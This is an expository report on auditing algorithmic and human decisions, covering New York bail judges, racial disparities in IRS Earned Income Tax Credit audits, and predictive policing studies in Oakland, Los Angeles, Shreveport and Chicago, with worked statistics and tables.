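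*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used differences between New York judges in this way. One of its policy simulations suggested that an algorithm could reduce crime (mainly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without more crime. The algorithm would release some people whom the judges had jailed, so the simulation had to estimate what those people would have done if released.

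The comparison also requires that the judges differ only in strictness. If the lenient judge was unusually good at choosing which 100 defendants to detain, part of the model's measured performance is due to her skill. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, points out that pooling the judges, as Kleinberg and colleagues did, assumes that they all have the same preferences and equally good private information.

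The rotation can also help to split a disparity into parts. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) examines 595,186 New York cases from 2008 to 2013, heard by 268 judges. The judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants, a gap of 7.2 percentage points, or 6.8 after adjusting for the court and the time. The aim was to estimate how much of the gap would remain between defendants who would have behaved the same way if released, judged by whether they would have failed to appear or been arrested again.

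For this they needed the share of each group that would commit misconduct if everyone were released. No judge released everyone, so they could not observe this share directly. Instead, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, and extended the curve to a release rate of 100%. Their most cautious version put the risk at 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants.

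| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no misconduct | 56.3% | 46.4% |
| Released, misconduct | 20.4% | 23.1% |
| Would commit misconduct if all went free (estimate) | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Release rate among those who would behave | 86% | 82% |
| Release rate among those who would not | 59% | 53% |

The fourth row divides 56.3 by 65.4 for white defendants and 46.4 by 56.4 for Black defendants. The last row divides the second row by the third. In both rows the judges release a larger share of white defendants, and the weighted average of the two gaps is about 4.7 points. After adjusting for court and time, Arnold and colleagues put it at 4.2 of the 6.8 points, or 62%. The remaining 2.6 points come from the difference in misconduct risk. When they extended a straight line instead of a flexible curve, the judges' decisions accounted for 5.4 points.

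Comparing defendants with the same charges and criminal records instead can hide part of the disparity. When the researchers added these controls, the disparity shrank from 4.2 points to 3.5. If judges give criminal records more weight than is justified by how well they predict risk, and Black defendants have longer records, that extra weight contributes to the disparity, and controlling for criminal records removes that contribution from the estimate.

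This design depends on cases being assigned to judges as if at random. The researchers found no significant relation between a judge's leniency and her defendants' characteristics, though the result for Black defendants was fairly close to significance (p = 0.10). The 2.6 points for risk also need careful interpretation, because heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods would produce more new arrests. Arnold and colleagues say they hold such earlier discrimination fixed and measure only what the bail decisions add.

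### Bounds on the missing outcomes

Extending a curve beyond the data is an educated guess. An auditor can avoid it by calculating the lowest and highest risk that the missing outcomes would allow. Of all white defendants, 20.4% were released and committed misconduct, and 23.3% stayed in jail. The share who would commit misconduct if all were released therefore lies between 20.4%, if none of the jailed defendants would have done so, and 43.7%, if all of them would have. For Black defendants, the range is 23.1% to 53.6%.

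These ranges hold whatever the missing outcomes are, but they overlap too much to show which group has the higher risk. They can still be used to test a conclusion. If the white risk is 34.6%, the Black risk would have to be 51.6% for the judges' decisions to contribute nothing to the disparity. That is close to the top of the range, and a 17-point gap between the groups would be almost twice the researchers' largest estimate.

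Lenient judges narrow the range because they leave fewer outcomes missing. Using judges with a release rate of 80%, Arnold and colleagues could conclude that the decisions added between 2 and 9 points to the disparity. With a release rate of 90%, the range was 4 to 7 points. This method avoids the assumption about the curve but gives a less precise answer, and it still requires the as-if-random assignment.

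Rambachan uses bounds to ask whether a judge predicts badly or merely has information or priorities that the model lacks. Suppose lenient judges release 95 of every 100 defendants of the same race and age whom a model scores as low-risk, and 5 of the 95 fail to appear. Even if the 5 detained defendants would all have failed to appear, at most 10 in 100 would fail to appear if everyone were released. A stricter judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, and 4 fail to appear. So at most 6 of the 20 she detains, or 30%, would have failed to appear.

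Suppose this judge also releases some defendants of the same race and age whom the model scores as high-risk, and 40% of them fail to appear. She is then releasing people with a 40% failure rate while detaining people whose rate can't be above 30%. If she were predicting correctly and applying one standard, everyone she released would look safer to her than everyone she detained. Nothing she might have noticed in the courtroom can explain the higher failure rate among those she released, because the 30% limit for those she detained holds even in the worst case. Without data from the lenient judges, the limit for her 20 detainees would be 100%, so the auditor could conclude nothing.

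*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) applied this test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases, 243,118 in all. At least 20% of these judges made systematic mistakes about who would fail to appear. They reacted too little to differences in risk between predictably safe and predictably risky defendants. The clearest violations all concerned defendants in the top or bottom fifth of predicted risk, and most concerned Black defendants. Every judge passed the test for defendants in the middle of the risk range.

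The 20% is a minimum, since a judge can make many mistakes without crossing the bounds. But it depends on the auditor's assumption about which characteristics a judge may care about for their own sake, apart from what they indicate about risk. If a judge may have a separate standard for every combination of characteristics, any pattern of decisions could be deliberate. The researchers tried four versions of the assumption. One held each judge to a single standard for all defendants, and the others let the standard vary by race, by race and age, or by race and type of charge. Between 20% and 32% of judges failed the test, depending on the version. A judge who cares about something unrecorded, such as whether a defendant is married, could still fail without having predicted badly.

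Changing the predicted outcome made a larger difference. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted new arrests as well as failures to appear, at least 64% of the judges failed the test. New York law at the time told judges to consider only the risk of failing to appear, so some of these judges may have been following the law.

Rambachan also estimated what would happen if an algorithm took over from the judges who failed the test. He scored each policy by its worst case within the bounds, combining failures to appear with the number of people detained. Automating only the decisions at the extremes of predicted risk never did worse than the judges and did up to 20% better. Automating all of their decisions did up to 25% worse under some ways of weighing detention against failures to appear. So a finding that judges make predictable mistakes doesn't justify replacing them on every case. (New York reformed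 its bail system in 2019, and none of these studies covers what came after.)

### The outcome test

Auditors often can't compare lenient and strict decision-makers and have only the results for the people selected. The outcome test is attractive because it needs only those results. If police search drivers from two groups and find contraband less often in one, an auditor using the test would conclude that they searched that group on weaker evidence. The same reasoning can apply to the default rates of borrowers whose loans a bank approved.

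Comparing the success rates of searches can suggest a double standard where there is none. Suppose the police search anyone whose chance of carrying contraband is above 10%, whichever group they belong to. In group A, half of the people searched have a 15% chance and half have a 75% chance, so 45% of searches succeed. In group B, everyone searched has a 15% chance, so 15% succeed. Group B's lower success rate would suggest that the police search its members on weaker evidence, even though the threshold is the same for both groups. The rates differ because group A includes some people who are very likely to be carrying contraband.

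The test can also miss a real double standard. Suppose the police search people in group C whenever the chance of success is above 5%, and half of those searched have a 6% chance and half have a 24% chance. Then 15% of searches succeed, as in group B, so the test detects no double standard. But the police are searching people in group C with a 6% chance, and they would not search people in group B with the same chance.

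Both errors come from inferring a rule's standard from the success rate, which averages over everyone who qualified, instead of from the people who barely qualified. In the first example, the least suspicious people searched have a 15% chance in both groups, which correctly suggests equal treatment. But a table of success rates isn't enough to identify these borderline people, and even full records may not be enough if officers noticed things they didn't write down.

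In the New York bail data, judges released Black defendants less often than white defendants who would have behaved the same way. A simple outcome test would wrongly suggest that judges had been more willing to take a risk on Black defendants, because 33.2% of released Black defendants committed misconduct, compared with 26.6% of released white defendants.

When cases are assigned to judges as if at random, researchers can study borderline cases by looking at people whom a lenient judge would release and a slightly stricter one would detain. Arnold and colleagues used these differences between judges in a further model of judges' behaviour, with stronger assumptions, and found evidence of racial bias in borderline cases. They also found statistical discrimination, in which judges treat people differently because they correctly believe that the groups' average risks differ. An outcome test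 can't detect this, even with the right borderline cases, because a judge who discriminates in this way holds both groups to the same standard of predicted risk.

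## Can correct predictions do harm because they serve the wrong goal?

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a small random sample of tax returns as well as those it suspects. Researchers can use these random audits to work out which returns a perfect predictor would have picked and compare them with the IRS's actual choices.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) analyzed about 148 million returns for the 2014 tax year, 780,000 ordinary audits of those returns, and nearly 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it neither records race nor uses it to select returns.

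### Measuring the gap without race records

The researchers didn't know anyone's race either, so they used each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate b, the probability that the taxpayer was Black. They then measured the gap in audit rates in two ways.

One method counts a taxpayer with b = 0.7 as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. This can hide part of a gap. Suppose 100 taxpayers all have b = 0.5, 50 of them are Black, and the IRS audits 4 of the Black taxpayers and 2 of the others. The method assigns three audits to each group and shows no gap.

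The other method fits a straight line to audit rates as b rises from 0 to 1 and takes the line's total rise as the gap. This can exaggerate. If Black people with more distinctively Black names tend to have lower incomes, and the IRS audits people on low incomes more, the line will be too steep. With D as the true gap, Y as whether the IRS audited someone and B as whether that person is Black,

weighted estimate = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

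straight-line estimate = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

The first covariance is positive if, among taxpayers with the same b, the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often. The second is positive if, among taxpayers of the same race, it audits those with a higher b more often. When both are positive, the true gap lies between the two estimates. To check whether they are, the researchers matched 2.5 million returns to North Carolina's voter registrations, which record race, and found that both were positive. The weighted method estimates audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, and the straight-line method estimates 1.71% and 0.36%.

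### The part played by the tax credit

Most of the gap involves the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports low- and middle-income workers. The credit is refundable, so if it exceeds the tax someone owes, the government pays them the difference. In 2014 it was worth up to $6,143 for a family with three or more children. The IRS audited 1.45% of EITC claimants and 0.31% of everyone else.

Elzayn and colleagues attribute 70–73% of the gap to the IRS auditing Black claimants of the credit more often than other claimants. They attribute another 20–21% to Black taxpayers claiming the credit more often, since the IRS audits claimants at a higher rate, and the remaining 7–8% to unequal audit rates among people who don't claim it.

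These shares depend on the reference group. In the weighted estimates, 32% of Black taxpayers and 17% of others claim the credit. Multiplying the difference in audit rates among claimants by the Black claim rate attributes 78% of the total gap to unequal treatment of claimants. Using the other group's claim rate attributes 41% to it. Across both estimation methods, the share ranges from 32% to 83%. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* still gives the older split from the 2023 working paper, nearly 80% and 15%. Unequal audit rates among claimants contribute to the gap in every version, but whether they account for most of it depends on the method.

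### Two goals, with and without prediction error

Black claimants tended to have more unpaid tax, but this doesn't explain the difference in audit rates, because the researchers found that the IRS audited Black claimants more than other claimants with similar amounts of unpaid tax. Staff probably didn't pick people by race either, since software selects most of these returns.

The researchers then simulated other ways of choosing claimants to audit. They treated the claimants in the random audits as the whole population, ranked them, and selected the top 1.45%, the same share as the IRS audited. One method, an oracle, ranked claimants by what the random audits had found. The other ranked them by the predictions of a model, built from many decision trees, that used largely the same information the IRS has when it selects returns. The researchers used each method once to find the most unpaid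 tax of any kind and once to find the most money overclaimed from the EITC and two other refundable credits.

| How returns are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits | 3.00% | 1.04% | 1.96 |
| All unpaid tax, oracle | 0.74% | 1.63% | −0.89 |
| All unpaid tax, model | 0.45% | 1.71% | −1.26 |
| Overclaimed credits, oracle | 2.31% | 1.23% | 1.08 |
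| Overclaimed credits, model | 2.84% | 1.09% | 1.75 |

Arithmetic on these rates, which is not the study's own decomposition, separates the effect of the goal from that of prediction error. Changing the goal from all unpaid tax to overclaimed credits moves the gap by 1.97 points when comparing oracles and 3.01 points when comparing models. Replacing the oracle with a model adds 0.67 points to the gap under the credit goal and subtracts 0.37 under the unpaid-tax goal. A Shapley average would attribute 2.49 points to the goal and 0.15 to prediction error, but the 0.15 is an average of two larger effects with opposite signs.

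These rates come from the weighted method. With the straight-line method, changing the goal shifts the gap by about 3 points between the oracles and 4.5 points between the models, so the goal still matters more than prediction error.

The credit oracle makes no mistakes, yet it selects Black claimants at nearly twice the rate of others. A better model for finding overclaimed credits could therefore narrow the gap in selection rates only from 1.75 points to 1.08.

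Everyone the credit oracle selects did overclaim. Whether selecting them is still unfair depends on what counts as equal treatment. In *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), IRS officials said that people with similar levels of noncompliance should face similar audit risk. If noncompliance means all the tax someone has failed to pay, the credit goal breaks that rule. The returns the credit oracle selects are short by $9,595 on average, while those the all-tax oracle selects are short by $22,578.

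### Children and hidden income

In one invented case, a man lives with his girlfriend and her son, helps support the boy, and claims the credit for him. He isn't entitled to it, because he is neither married to the mother nor related to the child. In another, a self-employed builder earns $90,000 but reports $20,000, which makes him look poor enough to qualify. Almost all of what the first man owes is overclaimed credit, but the builder mostly owes tax on hidden income, so a model that predicts only overclaimed credit misses most of what he owes.

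The random audits contain many returns that wrongly claim a dependant and many that understate business income. Of the returns that the credit oracle selects, 80% wrongly claim a dependant, usually a child, and 27% understate business income. For the all-tax oracle, the figures are 27% and 86%. The size of the credit limits how much a false claim for a child can be worth, but hidden income has no such limit.

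Errors over dependants are more common on Black claimants' returns than on other claimants' returns, at about 27% against 16% on weighted estimates. The study suggests that lower marriage rates contribute, because the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child. Other claimants are more likely to be in the top 1% for understated business income, at about 0.21% compared with 0.05% of Black claimants.

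It is harder to establish whether the IRS was pursuing overclaimed credits, because its selection models are confidential. Members of the research team saw how the selection worked, but IRS policy limits what they can publish. According to public documents, the main selection program, the Dependent Database, is meant to find people who don't qualify for refundable credits. The simulated credit model also produces a gap close to the real one, and actual audit rates follow predicted credit overclaims much more closely than predicted unpaid tax. This is good circumstantial evidence, but the simulated model is still a substitute for the real one, and 0.21 points of the actual gap remain unexplained.

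### Why the credit model widened the gap

Prediction errors don't always widen a gap. If a model made mistakes at the same rate in both groups, it would select more like a lottery and shrink whatever gap the oracle had. Elzayn and colleagues express this as

model's gap = oracle's gap × (1 − ν_B − π_B) + (1 − c) × (π_B − π_N) + c × (ν_N − ν_B)

where c is the share of non-Black claimants the oracle selects. The letter π stands for the false positive rate, ν for the false negative rate, and the subscripts B and N for Black and non-Black claimants. A false positive here is someone the model selects and the oracle would not, who may still have overclaimed a smaller amount.

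In the simulated credit model, the false positive rate was 2.24% for Black claimants and 0.89% for others, and the false negative rate was 72% for Black claimants and 82% for others. Mistakes in general shrank the oracle's gap by 0.80 points. But the difference in false positives added 1.33 points and the difference in false negatives added 0.13, so the gap grew by a net 0.67 points.

Missing data may be part of the cause. The IRS uses birth records to check whether a claimant is related to a child. For Black claimants, 54% of returns with dependants lacked the father's social security number, compared with 37% for others. Mothers' numbers were missing about equally often in both groups. This fits the finding that the gap in audit rates was largest for unmarried men claiming dependants.

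Recorded audit results may also be misleading. Many people never answer the IRS's letters, and the IRS then generally disallows their claims. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, warned in 2024 that because the IRS uses past results to plan new audits, it may be selecting the kinds of people who don't reply rather than people who broke the rules. IRS research has found that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply.

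Some of this gap could be closed without changing the goal. When the researchers removed six inputs strongly associated with race, their credit model performed about as well and produced a smaller gap. The real IRS model might not respond the same way.

### Whether someone underpaid, or by how much

After an agency decides which kind of unpaid tax to look for, it still has to choose between predicting whether someone underpaid and predicting how much. Suppose one taxpayer has a 90% chance of owing another $1,000 and a second has a 30% chance of owing another $20,000. A model that predicts whether tax is unpaid ranks the first taxpayer higher, while one that predicts the amount ranks the second higher, because the expected amount is $900 for the first and $6,000 for the second.

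Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, compared the two approaches for taxpayers at all incomes, using the same random audits. They first trained models to predict whether someone had underpaid by more than $200. More flexible models were more accurate, but they made the distribution of audits worse by moving audits from high-income to middle-income taxpayers. Standard fairness corrections reduced some of the differences between income groups at a steep cost in revenue. When the researchers predicted the amount underpaid instead, audits shifted substantially towards high incomes and found more unpaid tax. The resulting distribution was close to the one produced by selecting audits using the true amounts.

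Among EITC claimants, the effect on racial disparity is less clear. Elzayn and colleagues found that predicting whether a claimant's error exceeded $100, rather than the size of the error, raised the Black audit rate relative to others when the goal was to find all unpaid tax, but lowered it when the goal was to find overclaimed credits. If the IRS was looking for overclaimed credits, this choice doesn't explain the racial gap in its actual audits.

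The way an agency measures success may push it towards one choice. A separate inspector general's report, TIGTA (2025), describes the share of audits that end with no change to the tax as a key IRS measure of how well it selects returns. On that measure, an audit that finds $300 counts the same as one that finds $30,000. (The IRS also looks at the dollars assessed.)

### What a different goal would cost

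Checking a business's income and expenses takes more skill and time than asking for proof that a child lives with a claimant. Elzayn and colleagues put the average cost of examiners' time at $370 for an EITC return with substantial business income and $23 for any other. If the IRS switched from the simulated credit model to the all-tax model, the share of audited returns with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%. The yearly cost would rise from $13 million to $134 million. The unpaid tax identified by audits, before accounting for appeals and unpaid bills, would rise from about $2.3 billion to $4.1 billion.

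The IRS could find an extra $1.8 billion by spending an extra $121 million, but it would need the money and the examiners. With the original $13 million, it could do only about a tenth of the more expensive audits. At their average yield, these would find roughly $400 million, compared with $2.3 billion from the cheaper ones. Auditing the highest-ranked returns first would find more than that, but probably not enough to make up the difference.

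How an agency counts costs can change which audit ranks higher. For example, a $370 audit that finds $10,000 brings in more after costs than a $23 audit that finds $6,000 ($9,630 against $5,977). But the first finds only $27 per dollar spent, compared with $261 for the second. Elzayn and colleagues subtracted costs and found that the racial pattern barely changed. Black and colleagues found that maximising the return per dollar spent concentrated audits almost entirely on people with lower incomes, even when the model predicted dollar amounts.

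### The case for checking credits first

A limited budget is probably the best argument for the IRS's approach, but there are others. The agency has to protect programmes that lose a large share of their money to incorrect claims. Cohn (2026), in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*, reports that the share of refundable credits paid improperly rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025, or about $28.1 billion. Auditing a claim before the refund goes out can save the IRS from having to recover the money later. And a model that ranks claimants by all unpaid tax would find less overclaimed credit, averaging $2,174 per audit instead of $5,144.

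Politicians have also asked for these checks. In 1997 the Clinton administration agreed to stricter enforcement in a deal with House Republicans that preserved the credit's funding. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) says that Congress and government auditors later pressed the IRS to audit more claimants, and concludes that this pressure influenced how staff set the algorithms.

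These arguments justify checking credit claims, but they don't show that the IRS should put the man with his girlfriend's son ahead of the builder. Improper payments include honest mistakes about complicated rules. Federal law requires enough random audits to measure improper payments, but Elzayn and colleagues note that Congress does not require the IRS to prioritise them over other unpaid tax. Audits also burden people who have done nothing wrong. About two-thirds of EITC audits take place before the refund is paid, and the IRS typically freezes the refund during the audit. Some people who qualify may lose the credit because they can't produce the right documents. Changing the goal might not spare many of these people, though, because about 11% of the returns the simulated credit model selected had no unpaid tax, compared with 10% for the all-tax model.

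### What the IRS has changed

The IRS (2023) told Congress that its own work had confirmed the study's general findings and that it had begun changing how it selects EITC returns. According to TIGTA, the IRS introduced a new scoring model in 2024 and filled in many of the missing parental records, although fathers' details are still missing more often for Black and Hispanic claimants. The IRS also cut the number of new EITC audits by 53%, from 183,607 in fiscal year 2023 to 86,521 in fiscal year 2024.

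Cutting audits reduces the number of people affected, but it doesn't necessarily make selection more equal. In 2014, the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of others. If it had cut both rates by 53%, they would have fallen to about 1.41% and 0.49%. The gap would have shrunk from 1.96 percentage points to 0.92, but the IRS would still have audited Black claimants at 2.9 times the rate of others.

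Two pilots address the causes the study identified more directly. One uses machine learning to replace the existing rules and filters for checking eligibility for credits, so it may reduce prediction error while keeping much the same goal. The other selects claimants with doubtful-looking business expenses for audit by post, which tests the study's proposal to look beyond credits. The IRS expected preliminary results from this second pilot in June 2025.

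When TIGTA reported in May 2025, the IRS had set no target for reducing the disparity and said it was too early to publish results for the new scoring model. It agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year. The Treasury's advisory committee had been unable to determine whether the changes would work or to verify the IRS's claim that dishonest tax preparers partly explained the gap. The IRS estimated that Black taxpayers made up 20% of EITC claimants and 26% of those using high-risk preparers, a difference that seems too small to explain an audit rate about three times as high.

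The IRS now has fewer people for the more expensive audits. Money (2026) reported in May that the agency had lost nearly a third of its audit staff and planned to use more AI and fewer human auditors. Audits brought in $3.5 billion less in the 2025 fiscal year, according to *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* (CBS News). In September, *IRS audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) reported that audits still fell overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest taxpayers. More AI could help the agency choose better returns to audit, but someone still has to examine a builder's accounts. Unless the IRS can make those audits cheaper, the staff losses give it a reason to keep checking credits instead.

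## What do police audits attribute to the model, and what to police choices?

Random audits let researchers compare the IRS's choices with those of a perfect predictor. Police have no equivalent, because nobody searches homes at random to measure how much crime patrols miss. Researchers who audit police models rely instead on surveys, simulations and field trials. They have studied models that predict where crimes will happen, models that predict who will be involved, and face-recognition systems that pick out people the police are looking for.

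### Arrest records and patrols

Police usually learn about a burglary from the victim. Drug users rarely report themselves, so records of drug crime depend heavily on where officers go.

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) used a national health survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of Oakland, California. The estimates mostly followed population density. But police records for 2010 showed drug arrests concentrated in two areas with largely non-white, low-income populations. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

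Lum and Isaac then ran these records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a large vendor of predictive policing software. The algorithm comes from earthquake research and treats each crime as temporarily raising the risk of more crimes nearby:

expected crime rate in area r at time t = μ_r + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_i))

Here μ_r is the area's background rate, and the sum runs over the times t_i of past crimes recorded there. θ measures how strongly one crime raises the risk of others, and ω measures how quickly that effect fades. The formula doesn't use race, and The Markup (2021) reported the company's claim that this "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations". In the Oakland simulation, the formula would still have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal.

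This gap comes from the choice of predicted outcome, not from model error. The algorithm was predicting recorded drug crime, and the records were concentrated in those areas. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum writes that any reasonable model would have made similar predictions from the same data. However, no police force had made that choice with PredPol in Oakland. The simulation used none of the company's actual predictions, and critics objected that PredPol doesn't predict drug crime at all and that people don't always use drugs at home. Lum replies to the second objection that most drug use happens indoors, and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, which is less likely than dealing to happen far from home.

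More information can make a model trained on arrests worse at predicting behaviour. Suppose half the people in each of two neighbourhoods commit ten offences a year and the other half commit two. Police detect 20% of offences in the first neighbourhood and 5% in the second. Of the people they arrested last year, 74% in the first neighbourhood and 34% in the second will be arrested again this year. A model that uses neighbourhood to predict arrests will rate those arrested in the first neighbourhood as riskier, even though 71% of them are frequent offenders, compared with 80% in the second. The share is higher in the second because light policing catches few people who offend occasionally.

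*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, 2024) proves a general version of this. In a simplified model where neighbourhood affects policing but not behaviour, past arrests alone predict behaviour better than past arrests and neighbourhood together, but a test against new arrests would favour using both.

### How the feedback loop works

A police force can make its records less accurate by using them to plan patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) represents this with an urn containing balls of two colours, one for each area. An officer draws a ball to decide which area to patrol, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour if the patrol finds a crime.

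Suppose two areas have equal crime, but the north starts with 60 recorded crimes and the south with 40. The force divides its patrols 60:40, and on average the patrols find crimes in the same ratio, so the new records don't correct the original imbalance. The split can shift by chance early on, but it eventually settles at a level that depends on the starting records and luck, whatever the true crime rates.

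If crime rates differ slightly, the imbalance grows. In the next example, a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in the north and an 11% chance in the south. Each month, the force divides 1,000 patrols between the two areas in proportion to the crimes that patrols found in each the month before.

| Month | Patrols north | Patrols south | Crimes found north | Crimes found south | South's share of next month's patrols |
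|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 | 52% |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 | 55% |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 | 57% |
| 10 | 298 | 702 | 30 | 77 | 72% |
| 24 | 100 | 900 | 10 | 99 | 91% |

The first month's answer was right, since the south has 52% of the crime. After that, the force counts the south's extra crime twice, once in the records and again in the extra patrols it sends there. The ratio of south to north grows by a tenth each month. Ensign and colleagues prove that in their model the higher-crime area eventually receives every patrol.

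Dividing the crimes found by the number of visits still gives the true crime rates. In month 24, patrols found 10 crimes in 100 visits to the north (10%) and 99 in 900 visits to the south (11%). The remedy Ensign and colleagues propose has a similar effect. If an area receives 90% of patrols, the force discards 90% of the crimes that patrols find there before updating the model. When they applied this to a simulation of PredPol with Oakland data, its predictions fluctuated around the correct split instead of drifting away from it.

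Crimes that residents report also weaken the feedback loop, because they enter the records regardless of where police patrol. In one comparison of two Oakland areas, the first should have received 56.7% of patrols. The urn model sent every patrol there when the data included only crimes discovered by police. By the researchers' formula, giving residents' reports equal weight lowers that share to about 60%. However, their PredPol simulation still seemed prone to runaway feedback even when the data included many residents' reports.

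The loop therefore results mainly from deployment choices. A force can decide to predict reported burglaries instead of drug arrests, or to adjust its records for patrols, without buying a better algorithm. But these remedies assume that officers find crimes, and residents report them, in proportion to how many occur. If people in one area distrust the police and rarely call them, a model trained on reports will underestimate crime there.

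### Algorithms against analysts in Los Angeles

A field trial in Los Angeles tested a model that predicted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which victims usually report. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three police divisions received daily maps with 20 boxes to patrol, each 500 feet square. Each day's map was randomly selected to be either an algorithm's or a police analyst's, and officers didn't know which they had. The type of crime, the number of boxes and the instructions to officers were the same for both, so any difference in results comes from how the boxes were chosen.

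Mohler (2015) reported that the algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) compared arrests on days when police used the algorithm's predictions with arrests on days when they used the analysts'. The share of arrests by racial group didn't differ significantly. On algorithm days, total arrests in the divisions were the same or slightly lower, but arrests inside the prediction boxes were higher by between two-thirds and just over 100%.

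| Division | Arrests in analysts' boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, analysts | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

The algorithm's boxes also contained more crime, so arrests per crime were similar or lower. Brantingham and colleagues conclude that the predictions did not bias arrests. The absolute numbers also matter to the people living in the boxes. Arrests of Black people there rose from 82 to 182, and their share of all arrests rose from 49% to 56%. The change in racial shares was not statistically significant after adjusting for differences between divisions (p = 0.40), but with about 500 arrests in the boxes, the test could have missed a moderate change.

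The trial compared the model with human analysts, so any bias they shared would cancel out. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether arrests in general were biased, or whether stops and searches that led to no arrest increased. A feedback loop would also have been hard to detect, because days using the model and days using the analysts alternated in the same streets and contributed to the same crime records.

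These results don't contradict the Oakland simulation, which concerned a crime that police mostly discover themselves. Brantingham and colleagues say pessimism may be justified if a force predicts arrests, or crimes that officers have discretion over. The researchers' independence is a fair concern. The AI Incident Database carries a report that PredPol's founders did this research themselves, and R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* says several of the 2015 study's authors had a financial stake in the company.

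The algorithm's effect on crime was also less certain than its accuracy. With average patrol time, crime fell by an estimated 7.4% on days when police used the algorithm's predictions and 3.5% on days when they used the analysts' predictions, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm reduced crime more.

### Theory or implementation in Shreveport

In 2012, police in Shreveport, Louisiana, ran a trial in which predictions and police practice changed together. Three districts received maps of blocks where the department's own model predicted property crime in the coming month, while three similar districts used maps of recent crimes. Both groups had overtime money for special operations. The research organisation RAND evaluated the trial and found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with predictions.

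RAND offered three possible explanations. The trial may have been too small to detect a real effect, since it had only six districts and few crimes per month. The police may have failed to carry out the programme (implementation failure). Or the programme may not have been capable of reducing crime even if they had carried it out properly (theory failure).

There is plenty of evidence that police did not carry out the programme as planned. The plan called for monthly meetings to agree on a common strategy, but none took place. One command, covering two districts, spent 4,062 officer hours on the programme. It put two officers in each car, freed them from routine calls, and had them question people about property crime. The other command spent 1,172 hours and used single officers who still answered calls and concentrated on drugs and truancy. Across all three districts, monthly hours fell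 from 1,149 in June to 351 in December.

In the first command, property crime fell by 35% relative to its comparison districts during the first four months. This suggests the command's approach may have worked, but RAND warns against drawing conclusions from one command. Officer hours had already dropped by almost two-thirds in the fourth month, which is some evidence against the idea that more hours explain the fall in crime.

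The programme showed signs of theory failure too. Predicted hot spots changed so little that analysts switched from running the model weekly to running it monthly. If the same blocks stay risky, a map of past crimes may identify most of them, and a prediction adds little. The programme also never specified what officers should do when they reached a block.

An auditor can't tell how much each of these causes contributed to the null result, because the two groups of districts differed in their maps, tactics and hours at the same time. RAND recommends another trial in which both groups use the same tactics and put in the same effort, so that only the maps differ. That trial would measure the value of the predictions. Testing whether the first command's tactics worked would require a separate comparison in which both groups use the same maps.

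### Chicago's list of people

In March 2013, Chicago's police department gave its district commanders a Strategic Subject List of 426 people it considered at high risk of involvement in gun violence, as victims or offenders. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) studied what happened over the next year in *Predictions put into practice*.

The first version of the model predicted who would be killed. It used only two facts about a person, both from the previous five years. One was how many people arrested with them had later become homicide victims. The other was how many homicide victims they were linked to indirectly, through someone who had been arrested with each of them. Of the 426 people on the list, 0.7% were killed within a year, about 233 times the rate for residents without a criminal record. But the list contained only 3 of the city's 405 homicide victims.

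Sorting the victims by how they came to be left off the list shows how much better ranking could have helped.

| Homicide victims in the year | Number | Why the list missed them |
|---|---|---|
| No criminal record | 85 | The model covered only people with arrests |
| Arrested before, no link to an earlier victim | 253 | The model's two inputs showed no risk |
| Linked to an earlier victim, not listed | 64 | Ranking, size of the list and staff selection |
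| On the list | 3 | Not missed |

Even a perfect ranking of people with links could have identified only 67 of that year's 405 victims. Finding more would have required different inputs or a different choice of whom to score. If police had protected everyone on the actual list, they would have saved three of the victims, plus anyone killed by people on the list.

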